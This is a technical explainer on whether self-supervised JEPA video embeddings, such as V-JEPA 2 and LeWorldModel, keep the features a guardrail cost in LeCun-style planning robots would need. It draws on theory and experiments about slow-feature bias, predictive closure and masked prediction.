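# Do self-supervised visual embeddings contain the features a safety cost needs?

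## What is a guardrail cost, and what does it read?

Some AI systems choose their actions by planning. They use a model of how the world changes to predict the outcome of each candidate plan, then carry out the plan whose predicted outcome scores best on a numerical objective. A guardrail cost is a term in that objective that should be high whenever a plan would cause harm, so that harmful plans lose to harmless ones. In the systems discussed here, a neural network called the encoder turns each image or video clip into a list of numbers, called the latent or embedding. The later parts of the system, including the objective, receive the latent instead of the image, so a guardrail cost can respond only to information the latent contains.

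The best-known design of this kind is Yann LeCun's. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed an agent that learns largely by observation and whose behavior follows from the objective it minimizes. He has since left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He still expects future systems to be objective-driven, with guardrails built in, according to Digital Watch's session report *Steering the future of AI*.

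### The cost module in LeCun's design

LeCun's agent has six modules. A perception module, the encoder, estimates the current state of the world. The world model's network, the predictor, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and a cost module assigns each state a single number, which LeCun calls the state's energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". A short-term memory stores past and predicted states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

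Planning runs as a loop. The encoder turns the current observation into a state s[0]. The actor proposes actions a[0] to a[T], and the predictor computes the states s[1] to s[T] that would follow, each from the one before. The cost module adds up the costs of those predicted states, and the actor revises the actions to lower the total. Once the actor has found a sequence with a low total cost, the robot carries out the first action or first few, takes a new observation and starts again. Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the system also learns the world model and part of the cost.

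The cost has two parts:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), \qquad IC(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s)$$

TC, the trainable critic, estimates future costs and can take on subgoals. IC, the intrinsic cost, is a weighted sum of hard-wired terms, including the guardrails. LeCun wants IC closed to learning and to outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He is also wary of letting the configurator do much more than set the weights u<sub>i</sub>, because complex adjustments could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails".

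In LeCun's later talks, the guardrails have their own box in the diagram. LeCun (2023) used the phrase "guardrail objective" in slides for a talk at MIT, and LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, defined guardrail objectives as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". In that lecture, the task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, and it changes when the robot is given a new task. The guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way and stay the same across tasks.

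It is much less clear what the guardrail terms would compute. LeCun's 2022 examples for a robot include force overloads, dangerous electrical, chemical or thermal environments, and excessive power consumption. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* mentions damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints. Most of these protect the robot, and several could be measured by adding a sensor. LeCun also suggests that a robot might find people's pain unpleasant, but no sensor measures pain. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an analysis on an online forum, points out that LeCun's paper leaves the guardrail terms unspecified. Another forum post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, attributes the difficulty to the whole intrinsic cost module.

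Both objections are about which function the cost should be, but there is also a narrower question about its input. In LeCun's design, the cost module takes either the state the encoder has just produced or one the predictor has computed. Even a perfect guardrail function would need this latent state to differ between the harmful situation and the harmless one.

### How masked latent prediction trains the encoder

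LeCun proposes training the encoder with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Instead of filling in missing pixels, as an ordinary video-prediction model does, a JEPA predicts the latent of the missing part without reconstructing the image. This is called latent prediction. LeCun prefers it because nobody can forecast the exact ripples on a pond or the movement of a tree's leaves in the wind, and prediction becomes feasible when the encoder omits such details.

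Masked latent prediction is the variant in which the missing part is a hidden region of the same image or video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used it to train a video encoder of up to one billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. A single training step goes like this:

1. The program cuts a clip into small blocks, two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and removes some of them. The removed regions run through the whole length of the clip, so a neighboring frame does not give the answer away.
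2. The context encoder, which is the network in training, turns the remaining blocks into one vector each.
3. The predictor takes those vectors, together with placeholder tokens that mark the positions of the missing blocks, and outputs an estimate of the latent at each of those positions.
4. A target encoder processes the complete clip. Its vectors at the hidden positions serve as the correct answers.
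5. The loss is the sum of absolute differences (the L1 distance) between estimates and answers, at the hidden positions only. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, with x for the masked clip and y for the full one, the training minimizes

$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

Here E<sub>θ</sub> is the context encoder, P<sub>φ</sub> is the predictor and Δ<sub>y</sub> denotes the placeholders. The target encoder has the same design as the context encoder, but its weights are a running average of the context encoder's weights, moving less than 0.1% of the way toward them at each step. sg stands for stop-gradient, which means the training signal does not pass into the target encoder.

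Both precautions are meant to prevent collapse, in which the encoder maps every clip to the same vector, so the predictor is always right and the loss is zero. LeCun's 2022 paper favored a different defense, an explicit penalty that forces each component of the latent to vary across clips and discourages components from duplicating one another. He said of the averaging approach, in his 2024 Harvard talk, that "we don't completely understand why it works". The approach still produces rich latents. A small classifier on top of the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder identified the action in 77.3 percent of clips on Something-Something v2, a benchmark of hand movements with everyday objects.

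Avoiding collapse only guarantees that different clips generally get different latents. It doesn't determine which differences the latents preserve. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a JEPA as learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant", but the loss above rewards only predictability and has no term for relevance, whether to safety or to anything else.

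### Adding actions and a planner

V-JEPA 2 fills in gaps in video without accounting for what a robot might do. For planning, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on top of it. They named the combined system V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". They trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a tabletop robot arm by remote control. The clips had no labels for the task or for success.

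The frozen encoder converts each frame separately into a latent, a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers in all. The predictor receives these latents, the pose of the arm and gripper, and an action, which is a seven-number change in that pose. It learns to output the latent of the next frame. Part of the training runs the predictor for two steps on its own output, to limit the errors that build up when one prediction feeds the next. Because the encoder stays frozen, training on the robot data cannot add features to the latents beyond those the encoder learned from internet video.

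To give the robot a task, an operator supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns this goal image into a latent z<sub>g</sub>. If z<sub>k</sub> is the current latent and s<sub>k</sub> the current pose of the arm, the cost of a sequence of T actions is

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

The goal cost is the distance between the predicted final latent and the latent of the goal image. The planner minimizes it with the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples 800 action sequences at random, keeps the ten with the lowest cost, samples another 800 from a distribution fitted to those ten, and continues this way for ten rounds in total. The arm carries out the first action of the resulting sequence, and the planner starts over from a new camera frame. In two labs absent from the training data, the system picked up a cup and put it in the right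 place in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent.

A guardrail in LeCun's sense would turn the objective into something like

$$\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(\hat z_{k+t})$$

where ẑ<sub>k+t</sub> is the latent that the predictor computes for t steps ahead, G is the guardrail cost and λ is its weight. The published objective of V-JEPA 2-AC contains the first term and nothing else. It has no guardrail. This is the normal state of affairs: *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes distance to the goal latent as the standard planning cost for JEPA models. That paper's own concern is that the distance can have many local minima, where a planner gets stuck, and its remedy is a better goal cost.

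The closest thing to a restraint in V-JEPA 2-AC is a cap on the size of each action, which limits the arm to roughly 13 centimeters per step. Assran and colleagues imposed the cap because the model had seen few larger movements in training and predicts them less well. The arm could still hit a glass standing within 13 centimeters of the gripper.

Assran and colleagues planned only one step ahead (T = 1) because their tasks needed no more. With that setting, the guardrail sum in the extended formula would have a single term, so the planner would check only the next state, whereas LeCun proposed checking the whole trajectory. The guardrail cost is also only one part of the total cost. Even if G is immutable, a plan that gets much closer to the goal can have the lowest total despite a substantial guardrail cost, unless λ is very large.

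### A robot clears a table

Suppose a robot is clearing a dinner table, using a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC's and a goal image of a bare tabletop. A wine glass stands among the plates, and a person's hand may be resting near it. If the camera's view stops at the table's edge, the final scene matches the goal image equally well whether the glass is safely in the kitchen or in pieces on the floor. The guardrail cost has to distinguish these outcomes, which requires three different kinds of features.

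Fragility is a disposition. A fragile glass would break under a knock that a steel cup would survive, and this is true even if nobody ever knocks it. A picture of the intact glass can show things that usually go with fragility, such as transparency and a thin stem, but not whether the glass would break. A clear plastic copy may look almost the same.

Human presence is a fact about the scene at one moment, so a single frame is enough to show a hand on the table, as long as the hand is in view.

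Damage is irreversible when the current state is worse than an earlier one and no available action leads back. A robot can stand a tipped glass up again, but it cannot restore a broken one. LeCun's cost terms take one state as input, and V-JEPA 2-AC encodes one frame at a time, so neither includes an earlier state for comparison. A guardrail that simply penalized visible shards would also penalize a robot that arrived after the glass broke. A cost for irreversible damage needs to compare at least two latents and include some estimate of what can be undone.

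### Four conditions on a feature

A guardrail can act on one of these features only if the sensor can detect it, the latent retains it, the cost can read it, and the predictor preserves it in its predicted future latents. The information passes through these stages in that order, and information lost at one stage is not recovered at the next.

Visibility depends on the hardware. V-JEPA 2-AC works from one uncalibrated, low-resolution color camera. If a serving dish hides the hand, the image is the same with or without the hand, so no encoder can distinguish the two cases. A second camera might capture the hidden hand.

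Whether the latent keeps a visible feature depends on the encoder. LeCun observes that when an encoder maps several scenes to the same latent, they all get the same energy. He counts this as a strength because a car's latent can leave out the trees beside the road, which makes prediction easier. But if the scene with the hand and the scene without it share a latent, the guardrail G also returns the same number for both, whatever function G is. Assran and colleagues write that their own system's capabilities are "inherently limited by the state information encoded" in the latent.

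The latent can also contain a feature in a form that the cost fails to extract. None of its 360,000 numbers is labeled "hand". The usual way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a small model that reads one named feature from the frozen latent, and a workable guardrail would probably need a similar component. A trained component fits awkwardly with LeCun's demand for a hard-wired cost. One could lock the probe after training, but the encoder would have to stay locked too, because further training would change what the numbers mean.

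Preservation is the easiest condition to overlook, because tests on real images do not test it. During planning, the guardrail scores latents that come from the predictor, not from photographs. Assran and colleagues trained a separate network to turn such latents back into pictures. The predicted cup moved with the gripper when the gripper had closed on it, and stayed in place when the gripper remained open. So the predictor preserves some facts about objects, but by the last frame of one sequence it had placed the cup slightly lower than the real one.

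People are harder to predict than cups, and V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor takes the robot's actions as input but not the person's. LeCun's design allowed for this uncertainty with an additional variable that represents different possible futures, so that a planner could prepare for the worst of them. V-JEPA 2-AC has no such variable. It predicts one future for each plan, so it cannot represent both the possibility that a person's hand stays put and the possibility that it reaches for the glass.

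*JEPA-Shield* (2026), a robotics paper that builds safety checks on top of a frozen JEPA, notes that a probe's safety estimates for predicted latents reflect errors in both the predicted trajectory and the probe's mapping from latent to danger. A probe that finds the hand in every real frame may therefore still miss it in the predicted ones used to choose the robot's actions.

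## Which features does latent prediction keep?

In latent prediction, the encoder computes both the predictor's input and the latent that the predictor has to match. Because this target isn't fixed, training can lower the error either by predicting better or by encoding things that are easier to predict.

Most of the theory deals with the simplest case, in which the model predicts the latent of the next observation. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the training loss for this case as

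$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(X_t)) - f(X_{t+1}) \rVert^2 + \beta\, R(f(X_t))$$

where X<sub>t</sub> is the observation at time t, f is the encoder and g is the predictor. The term R, with weight β, prevents collapse by pushing the latents toward a prescribed spread. The encoder f appears on both sides of the subtraction. One encoder might report the position of a wine glass and another the pattern of the tablecloth. If both have the right spread and the predictor does equally well with both, their loss is the same. A model that reconstructs pixels has less freedom, because the glass and the tablecloth are both in the picture it has to produce.

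### A bias toward slow features

Sobal and colleagues trained small JEPAs on videos of a dot moving inside a square (*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, 2022). The encoder used three convolutional layers to turn each 28-by-28-pixel frame into 512 numbers, and the predictor received the dot's displacement as the action. The researchers added distracting background noise that either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within each clip and differed between clips. After training, they used a linear probe to test whether the dot's position could be read from the predicted latents.

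With changing noise, the JEPAs tracked the dot at least as well as a pixel-reconstruction model did. But they lost the dot when the noise was fixed, while the reconstruction model still tracked it in noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

Suppose the encoder copies the background noise s into the latent and ignores the dot, and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The next frame has the same background, so its latent is also s, and the prediction error is ‖s − s‖² = 0. The anti-collapse penalty is also zero, because the noise varies from clip to clip and its pixels are independent. The total loss is therefore zero, and encoding the dot cannot reduce it.

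In another test, each video had a stationary dot, a dot that followed the actions and a dot that moved at random. The table gives the probe's position error for the first two, in a square with sides of length 1. SimCLR and VICReg are methods for preventing collapse. SimCLR pushes the latents of different clips apart, and VICReg uses the kind of variance penalty LeCun favored in 2022.

| Training method | Stationary dot | Dot moved by the actions |
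|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.066 | 0.277 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.025 | 0.193 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.265 | 0.235 |

The VICReg model located the controllable dot less accurately than an untrained network, even though the predictor received every action it needed to follow the dot. Sobal and colleagues call their dataset a toy and say it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models. They guess that a JEPA trained on dash-cam video might encode the clouds, which are easy to predict, but not the traffic.

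The same failure has since appeared in LeWorldModel, a newer JEPA whose encoder and predictor learn together from pixels. In *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models*, Bui, Pippos and Dayoub (2026) trained LeWorldModel on videos of a simulated robot arm with fixed noise added. With the noise, linear probes could no longer recover the position of the gripper or of the cube it was handling.

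Slow features can also be useful. On clean data, Bui and colleagues kept only the 42 slowest directions of the latent, those that change least between consecutive frames. In a version of the model that reads 3D point clouds, probe estimates from these directions had a correlation of 0.948 with the cube's true position and 0.470 with the gripper's. Objects on a table stay still until the robot moves them, so the slow directions encoded the objects and the fast ones encoded the arm. This separation did not appear in a world model built on DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on internet images. Bui and colleagues also warn that slowness no longer indicates relevance where other things move on their own. This would apply at the dinner table, where people reach for glasses.

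### How noisy features fade

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, worked out the training process exactly for a simplified network. Their encoder is linear and has L layers. Each feature is one coordinate of the input, independent of the others, and the key quantity is its regression coefficient

$$\rho = \frac{\text{covariance of the feature's input and target values}}{\text{variance of its input value}}$$

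This is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the target from the input. It is close to 1 for a feature that carries over intact and close to 0 for one that noise dominates. At the end of training, the encoder gives the feature a weight of

$$w_{\text{JEPA}} = \rho^{L}, \qquad w_{\text{pixels}} = \rho^{L/(L+1)}$$

where the second formula is for a network that reconstructs the target itself. With five layers, a JEPA gives a feature with ρ = 0.9 a weight of 0.59 and a feature with ρ = 0.5 a weight of 0.03. The corresponding weights under reconstruction are 0.92 and 0.56. Latent prediction therefore suppresses the noisier feature far more strongly, and the suppression grows with depth. Timing matters as well. When two features have the same covariance, the JEPA learns the one with the higher ρ first, so a training run that stops early may miss the noisy one.

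For video, Littwin and colleagues modeled each frame as a sum of fixed images whose brightness fluctuates over time, plus noise. In that model, ρ is lower when the brightness fluctuates quickly or the noise is strong, which links their result to the slow-feature bias.

A probe could still recover a feature with a weight of 0.03 by scaling it back up. But the goal cost in a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC adds up raw differences between latents, so the feature would barely affect the total.

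The theory assumes that no feature helps to predict any other. Real scenes often violate this assumption. A traffic light may change unpredictably, but its color is a good predictor of whether a waiting cyclist will move.

### Why training selects sets of features

Levy and colleagues argue that training therefore selects whole sets of features. They define a feature as any quantity one can compute from an observation, and the latent represents a feature if its value can be read back from the latent. Their result uses entropy and mutual information. Entropy is the uncertainty in a value, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one value reduces the uncertainty about another.

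The proof assumes that the regularizer gives every encoder's latents the same distribution P, and so the same entropy H(P). The mutual information between the present latent and the next one is H(P) minus the uncertainty about the next latent that remains given the present one. If the prediction errors are Gaussian, with variance σ in each of the latent's k components, the squared error is kσ and the remaining uncertainty is (k/2) log(2πeσ) plus a constant. Both increase with σ, so the encoder with the smallest error is also the one with the greatest mutual information. (Without the Gaussian assumption, training maximizes only a lower bound on it.) The last step replaces the latent with the complete set of features it represents, which carries the same information:

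$$S^* \in \arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

Here Y<sub>t</sub>(S) denotes the values of all the features in S at time t. A set is feasible if an encoder can represent all its features and its entropy equals H(P), so it exactly fills the latent. Among feasible sets, training favors the one with the greatest mutual information between its current and next values. Levy and colleagues call this set the predictive closure.

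The score splits into parts that are easier to interpret:

$$I(Y_t;\, Y_{t+1}) = H(P) - \underbrace{H(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} - \underbrace{I(X_t;\, Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is what the whole present observation leaves unknown about the next values of the set of kept features. Keeping a traffic light that changes at random adds to this uncertainty, because nobody can foresee its next color. Predictive leakage is information about the set's next values that the present observation contains but the set lacks. Dropping the light while keeping a cyclist adds leakage, because the light would have helped predict the cyclist.

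The formula explains the earlier findings on noise. A fixed background adds nothing to either term, while a background that changes at random adds all its entropy to the aleatoric term. The formula also fits two results from other small models. Pendharkar's JEPA dropped a random visual cue, and a Pong model encoded the score but suppressed the ball. The formula explains the three-dot test less well. Given the actions, the controllable dot is as predictable as the stationary one, so the formula gives no reason to favor either, but the trained models clearly favored the stationary dot. The formula describes an ideally trained encoder and doesn't account for how easily real training finds each solution.

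### An example with two bits

Suppose the latent holds two bits. The scene has a warning light L, which is on or off at random at each step, and a feature C that copies L one step later. It also has two background bits, B₁ and B₂, which are set at random for each clip and stay fixed throughout it. Each of the four features has an entropy of one bit, so the latent can hold any two.

| Features in the latent | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Score |
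|---|---|---|---|
| L and C | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| L and B₁ | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| C and B₁ | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B₁ and B₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |

If the latent holds the warning light L and the feature it controls, C, the present value of L determines the next value of C, but nothing determines the next value of L, so the pair scores one bit. If the latent keeps C but drops L, C's next value can still be predicted from the scene but not from the latent, and that missing bit is leakage. The two background bits each predict their own next value perfectly, so together they score two bits and displace both L and C.

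A larger latent helps only if static detail doesn't fill it. A four-bit latent can hold all four features, which together score three bits. But if the scene has two more background bits, the four background bits score four and displace L and C again.

### The collage experiments

Levy and colleagues tested their account on sequences of collages made from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The encoder was a small convolutional network, and the latent had only three numbers, so encoding one feature left less room for the others. They used small nonlinear probes to predict each feature from the frozen latent, with chance accuracy at 50 percent. Except where noted, they trained each configuration three times.

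The traffic-light test used two photographs and a small patch of random color. At every step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability q, the patch's color determined which one was replaced, and otherwise the choice was random. As q rose from 0 to 1, the color became more useful for predicting the photographs, and the probes read it more accurately, even though the color itself stayed equally unpredictable. This would be unexpected if latent prediction ranked features by their own predictability.

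In the set-switching test, four photographs occupied two pairs of positions, A/B and C/D. In the next frame, either a photograph reappeared in the other position of its pair or a random new one appeared there. The researchers changed only the probability that C's photograph would reappear at D, from 0.60 to 1. As this probability rose, the latent held more information about C and D and less about A and B, although nothing about A and B had changed. A feature can therefore disappear from the latent because something unrelated to it has become easier to predict.

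The last selection test kept the pair A/B and enlarged the competing group from 2 photographs to 4, 8 and 16, with the same average predictability. In all three runs, the probes' accuracy on the competing group fell at each step, and at 16 photographs they read A and B more accurately than the group. The size and layout of the photographs also changed as the group grew, so capacity may not be the only cause. With weaker regularization, the probes read A and B more accurately than the 16-photograph group in only one of three runs.

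In two further tests, the researchers tried to steer the selection by targeting photograph C alone. In one, which used a single training run per setting, they added an auxiliary loss that rewarded the encoder for reconstructing a coarse version of C. At the loss's highest weight, the probes read D almost as well as C, even though D was never a reconstruction target, and A and B became less readable. In the other, the predictor received C directly through a second encoder. D became more readable when C's photograph reappeared there with a probability of at least 0.75, and less readable at 0.60. Readability improved throughout for A but mostly declined for B, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain this difference.

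The second steering test may matter for robots, because a predictor receives the robot's actions in the same way. Levy and colleagues infer that training with actions should favor features the robot affects, though they have not tried it with real actions. V-JEPA 2's encoder is frozen, so training with actions does not change which features it keeps.

### Fragility, people and damage under the theory

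None of these experiments involved fragility, human presence or damage. What the formula implies for them is inference.

Fragility counts as a feature only through its visible signs, such as a glass's thin stem, because Levy and colleagues require that a feature be computable from the observation. These signs, the tablecloth's pattern and the grain of the wood are all static, so keeping them carries no penalty. When the scene has more static detail than the latent can hold, all purely static sets get the same top score, and the formula does not determine which one is kept. The stem gets no advantage from helping to predict what a knock will do, because a set that includes it cannot score above the maximum. Real features are never perfectly static, so a small advantage could still break the tie, but the stem would have that advantage only if the training videos showed glasses breaking.

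A person who sits at the table throughout a clip is a slow feature. A moving hand is harder to predict, but hands cause much of the motion in household video, so they help predict other motion, as the useful traffic light does. The formula favors keeping hands if the latent also holds the objects they move. But in recordings of a robot working alone, if a person appears in one clip in a thousand, the person's presence has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits, and including it can raise the score by at most twice that. The score averages over all clips and gives no extra weight to the rare ones a guardrail exists for.

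The formula favors features that describe the aftermath of an accident, such as shards of glass on the floor, because they persist. It favors the break itself less, because the break lasts a fraction of a second and is hard to predict. Irreversibility is even harder to capture, because a feature here is a function of one observation. It could count as a feature only if the observation were a clip long enough to show the glass before and after it broke, and even then the clip would not show whether anyone could undo the change.

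### How much carries over to masked prediction

The slow-feature experiments and the proof of predictive closure concern next-step prediction, and the experiments used small models. The proof does not cover V-JEPA 2, which learned from masked clips and used a moving target encoder that does not fix the distribution of the latents.

Latent prediction also leaves open which features the encoder keeps. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that, with the best possible predictor, the masked loss is lowest when the encoder's output contains everything in the visible patches that helps to predict the target latent. The loss requires nothing else, so if simple interpolation from neighboring patches is enough, the encoder need not represent what the picture shows. Since the target comes from a running average of the same encoder, an encoder that relies on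 interpolation also makes its own targets easier to interpolate.

Researchers tested how the shape of the mask affects the features by training small I-JEPA models, the image version of masked latent prediction, on 100 classes of photographs. Every mask hid the same area. A linear classifier on the frozen latents reached 64.3 percent accuracy when the mask hid four blocks, 40.8 percent with scattered patches and 40.3 percent with thin strips. When the researchers replaced the target encoder, which normally updates during training, with a frozen one, the gap between blocks and scattered patches shrank from 19 points to 1.5. So the mask affects the features mostly through the targets the model produces for itself during training.

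Masking probably also changes which features are easy to predict. In next-frame prediction, fixed background noise is the easiest target because the next frame repeats it. V-JEPA 2's masks hide a region for the whole clip, so the predictor can't copy that region's noise from another frame. The visible patches do reveal the lighting, the kind of room, the camera's movement and the rest of any object that crosses the mask's edge. The slow-feature bias might then become a bias toward features that extend across the picture, which would favor a person over a small glass. None of these studies tested this conjecture.

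The linear theory has a closer counterpart. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, analyzed a linear JEPA with both masking and a moving target encoder. Early in training, a direction in the data grows out of the collapsed state if

$$\mu = \frac{c}{a} \cdot \frac{q}{p} > 1$$

where c is that direction's covariance between the full and the masked input, a is its variance in the masked input, and q/p depends on the predictor. The ratio c/a has the same form as Littwin and colleagues' regression coefficient, so the preference for whatever carries over survives masking in this model. The analysis covers only the start of training, and its directions are mathematical combinations of inputs that need not match anything with a name.

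A feature that carries over can still be hard to read from the embedding. In *Shared Is Not Enough*, Kakati (2026) generated pairs of grainy images in which every underlying factor was known, and trained I-JEPA encoders with 0.7 million parameters on them. The patterns had the same shape in both images of a pair, and a probe measured how readable that shape was from the embeddings. With a predictor half as wide and half as deep as the encoder, the proportions of one standard I-JEPA model, the median readability score for shape was about 40 percent of SimCLR's on the same images. When Kakati made the predictor as wide as the encoder, I-JEPA beat SimCLR in every run. Larger released I-JEPA models have even narrower predictors relative to their encoders, so a faint feature could be hard to read from their embeddings, but Kakati studied only one factor in one simulator. The probe also scored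 higher for shape on an untrained encoder than on any trained one, so training may have made the shape harder to read without removing it.

Levy and colleagues' model differs most from the large video models in the size of its latent, which had three numbers, while V-JEPA 2 produces about 360,000 for each frame. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that when a JEPA predicts the next state from the present one and an action, a latent of k numbers can preserve at most the k strongest statistical links between present and next states. A larger latent therefore has to leave out fewer of them, and V-JEPA 2's may have room for the glass, the hand and the tablecloth at once. But a million hours of internet video also contain far more to encode than a few photographs in a collage, and Levy and colleagues made their latent tiny to reproduce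 that shortage of room. They tested only the direction of each effect and left its size in large models trained on natural video to future work.

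## Can an encoder drop something that is plainly visible and matters?

An encoder can drop something in view even when its latent has room for it. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, gave small encoders latents of up to 1,024 numbers for images of 144 pixels. The encoders trained by plain latent prediction still dropped a patch in the corner of the image, even though the patch determined which action was correct.

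### A patch the agent needs and cannot predict

The main test uses 12-by-12-pixel grayscale images. In each image, a 3-by-3-pixel patch takes one of two values, and the wave pattern behind it shifts by a fixed amount at every step. Pendharkar varied two properties of the patch independently. The patch is controllable if the agent's action flips it, and relevant if the agent earns a reward only when its action matches the patch's value. Of the four combinations, the uncontrollable but relevant patch is the most like a hazard, because a robot does not control whether a hand is on the table, but its best action depends on whether one is there.

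A separate setting determines the probability that an uncontrollable patch keeps its value at the next step. At 0.5 the patch is equally likely to keep its value or change, and at 1 it never changes. The reward depends on the patch in the same way throughout, so this setting changes only the patch's predictability.

Pendharkar compared six training methods on the same encoder design. One reconstructed the pixels, and the other five were JEPAs: a plain one, one whose predictor received the agent's action, two that also learned to infer the action from the latents, and one that also learned from reward labels. All five JEPAs had a variance penalty and a moving-average target encoder, the two defenses against collapse described earlier. The table shows a linear probe's accuracy for the patch, averaged over three runs, when the uncontrollable patch was set by a coin flip, so chance accuracy is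 0.50.

| Training method | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| JEPA, predictor given actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA, infers actions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

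The reward-trained JEPA kept the patch only when it mattered, while reconstruction kept it either way. The 0.67 is an average of three runs, one of which reached 1.00 while the other two stayed near chance.

The table leaves out the second JEPA that infers actions because its result depended on how the agent behaved. With random actions, the probe's accuracy on the uncontrollable, relevant patch was 0.52. When the agent mostly chose the rewarded action, accuracy rose to 1.00 because the action then indicated the patch's value. Training an encoder on recordings of people reacting to a hazard might help it in the same way.

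Pendharkar ruled out three other explanations. The encoders that dropped the patch had not collapsed. Their latents had an effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary) between 38 and 42, so they were encoding plenty of other detail. Increasing the latent from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the plain JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56, which suggests the latent was not too small. He also found essentially none of the patch's one bit when he estimated mutual information with a small neural network, so the patch was not merely hard to read with a linear probe.

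The result held in a second scene, a small grid world, where plain JEPA again scored 0.51 and the reward-trained version 1.00. In a third scene, plain JEPA's accuracy rose from 0.61 with a coin-flip patch to 1.00 with a constant one. Reconstruction scored 1.00 with both patches.

This patch is nearly the hardest case for latent prediction because its next value is random and, as Levy and colleagues point out, doesn't help predict anything else in the picture. A hand on a table, by contrast, is usually still there in the next frame, and it moves other objects.

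Unpredictability does not explain every result in the table. Pendharkar describes the patch that is both controllable and relevant as a trivial case that every method keeps, but two of the JEPAs lost it. This makes sense for the plain JEPA, which never learns which action the agent took. But the JEPA that receives the action can work out the patch's next value exactly from its present one, and it still scored 0.51.

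The encoder kept the patch when a small share of the training transitions had reward labels. Accuracy was 0.72 with labels on 1 percent of the transitions, 0.77 with 2 percent and 1.00 with 5 percent. Pendharkar counts a feature as kept if accuracy is at least 0.75, so the smallest share that passed was 2 percent, or 400 of the 20,000 transitions. But those labels were unusually informative because the patch took each value about half the time. If a hazard appeared in one transition in a thousand, 400 randomly chosen labels would probably not include any examples of it.

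### The score survives and the ball does not

The features in ordinary video games are less contrived, since they move smoothly and follow rules. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel from scratch on three simple games. In Pong the agent moves two bats to hit a ball. In Golf it steers a ball across a wooden surface past sliding bars and a rotating cross, and in Dino it makes a dinosaur jump over cactuses. The encoder, a small vision transformer, produced 192 numbers per frame. Six to eight numbers would describe everything in these games except the speeds, so the embedding had more than enough room.

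The researchers used deep nonlinear probes to test whether information was present in any form. An error of 1 in the table means the probe did no better than guessing the average, and 0 means a perfect reading. The agent controls the bats in Pong and the ball in Golf.

| Encoder | Pong score | Pong ball | Pong bats | Golf wood texture | Golf ball | Golf bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.003 | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.084 | 0.942 | 1.002 |
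| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.012 | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.110 | 0.909 | 1.001 |
| Trained to infer actions | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.003 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| Untrained | 0.115 | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.857 |

With default settings, the encoder kept Pong's slowly changing score but lost the ball and both bats. In Golf, it kept the wood grain but lost the bars, even though hitting one ends the game. A strong probe failed to recover the lost objects. A guardrail against hitting the bars would have had no information about them from the embedding.

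The untrained encoder held far more information about Pong's ball than the trained one, so training removed it. Karmann and colleagues observed the same thing during training in Dino, where the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps, then climbed back to 1.0 by step 20,000. The training loss did not reflect this, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have thought the run was successful.

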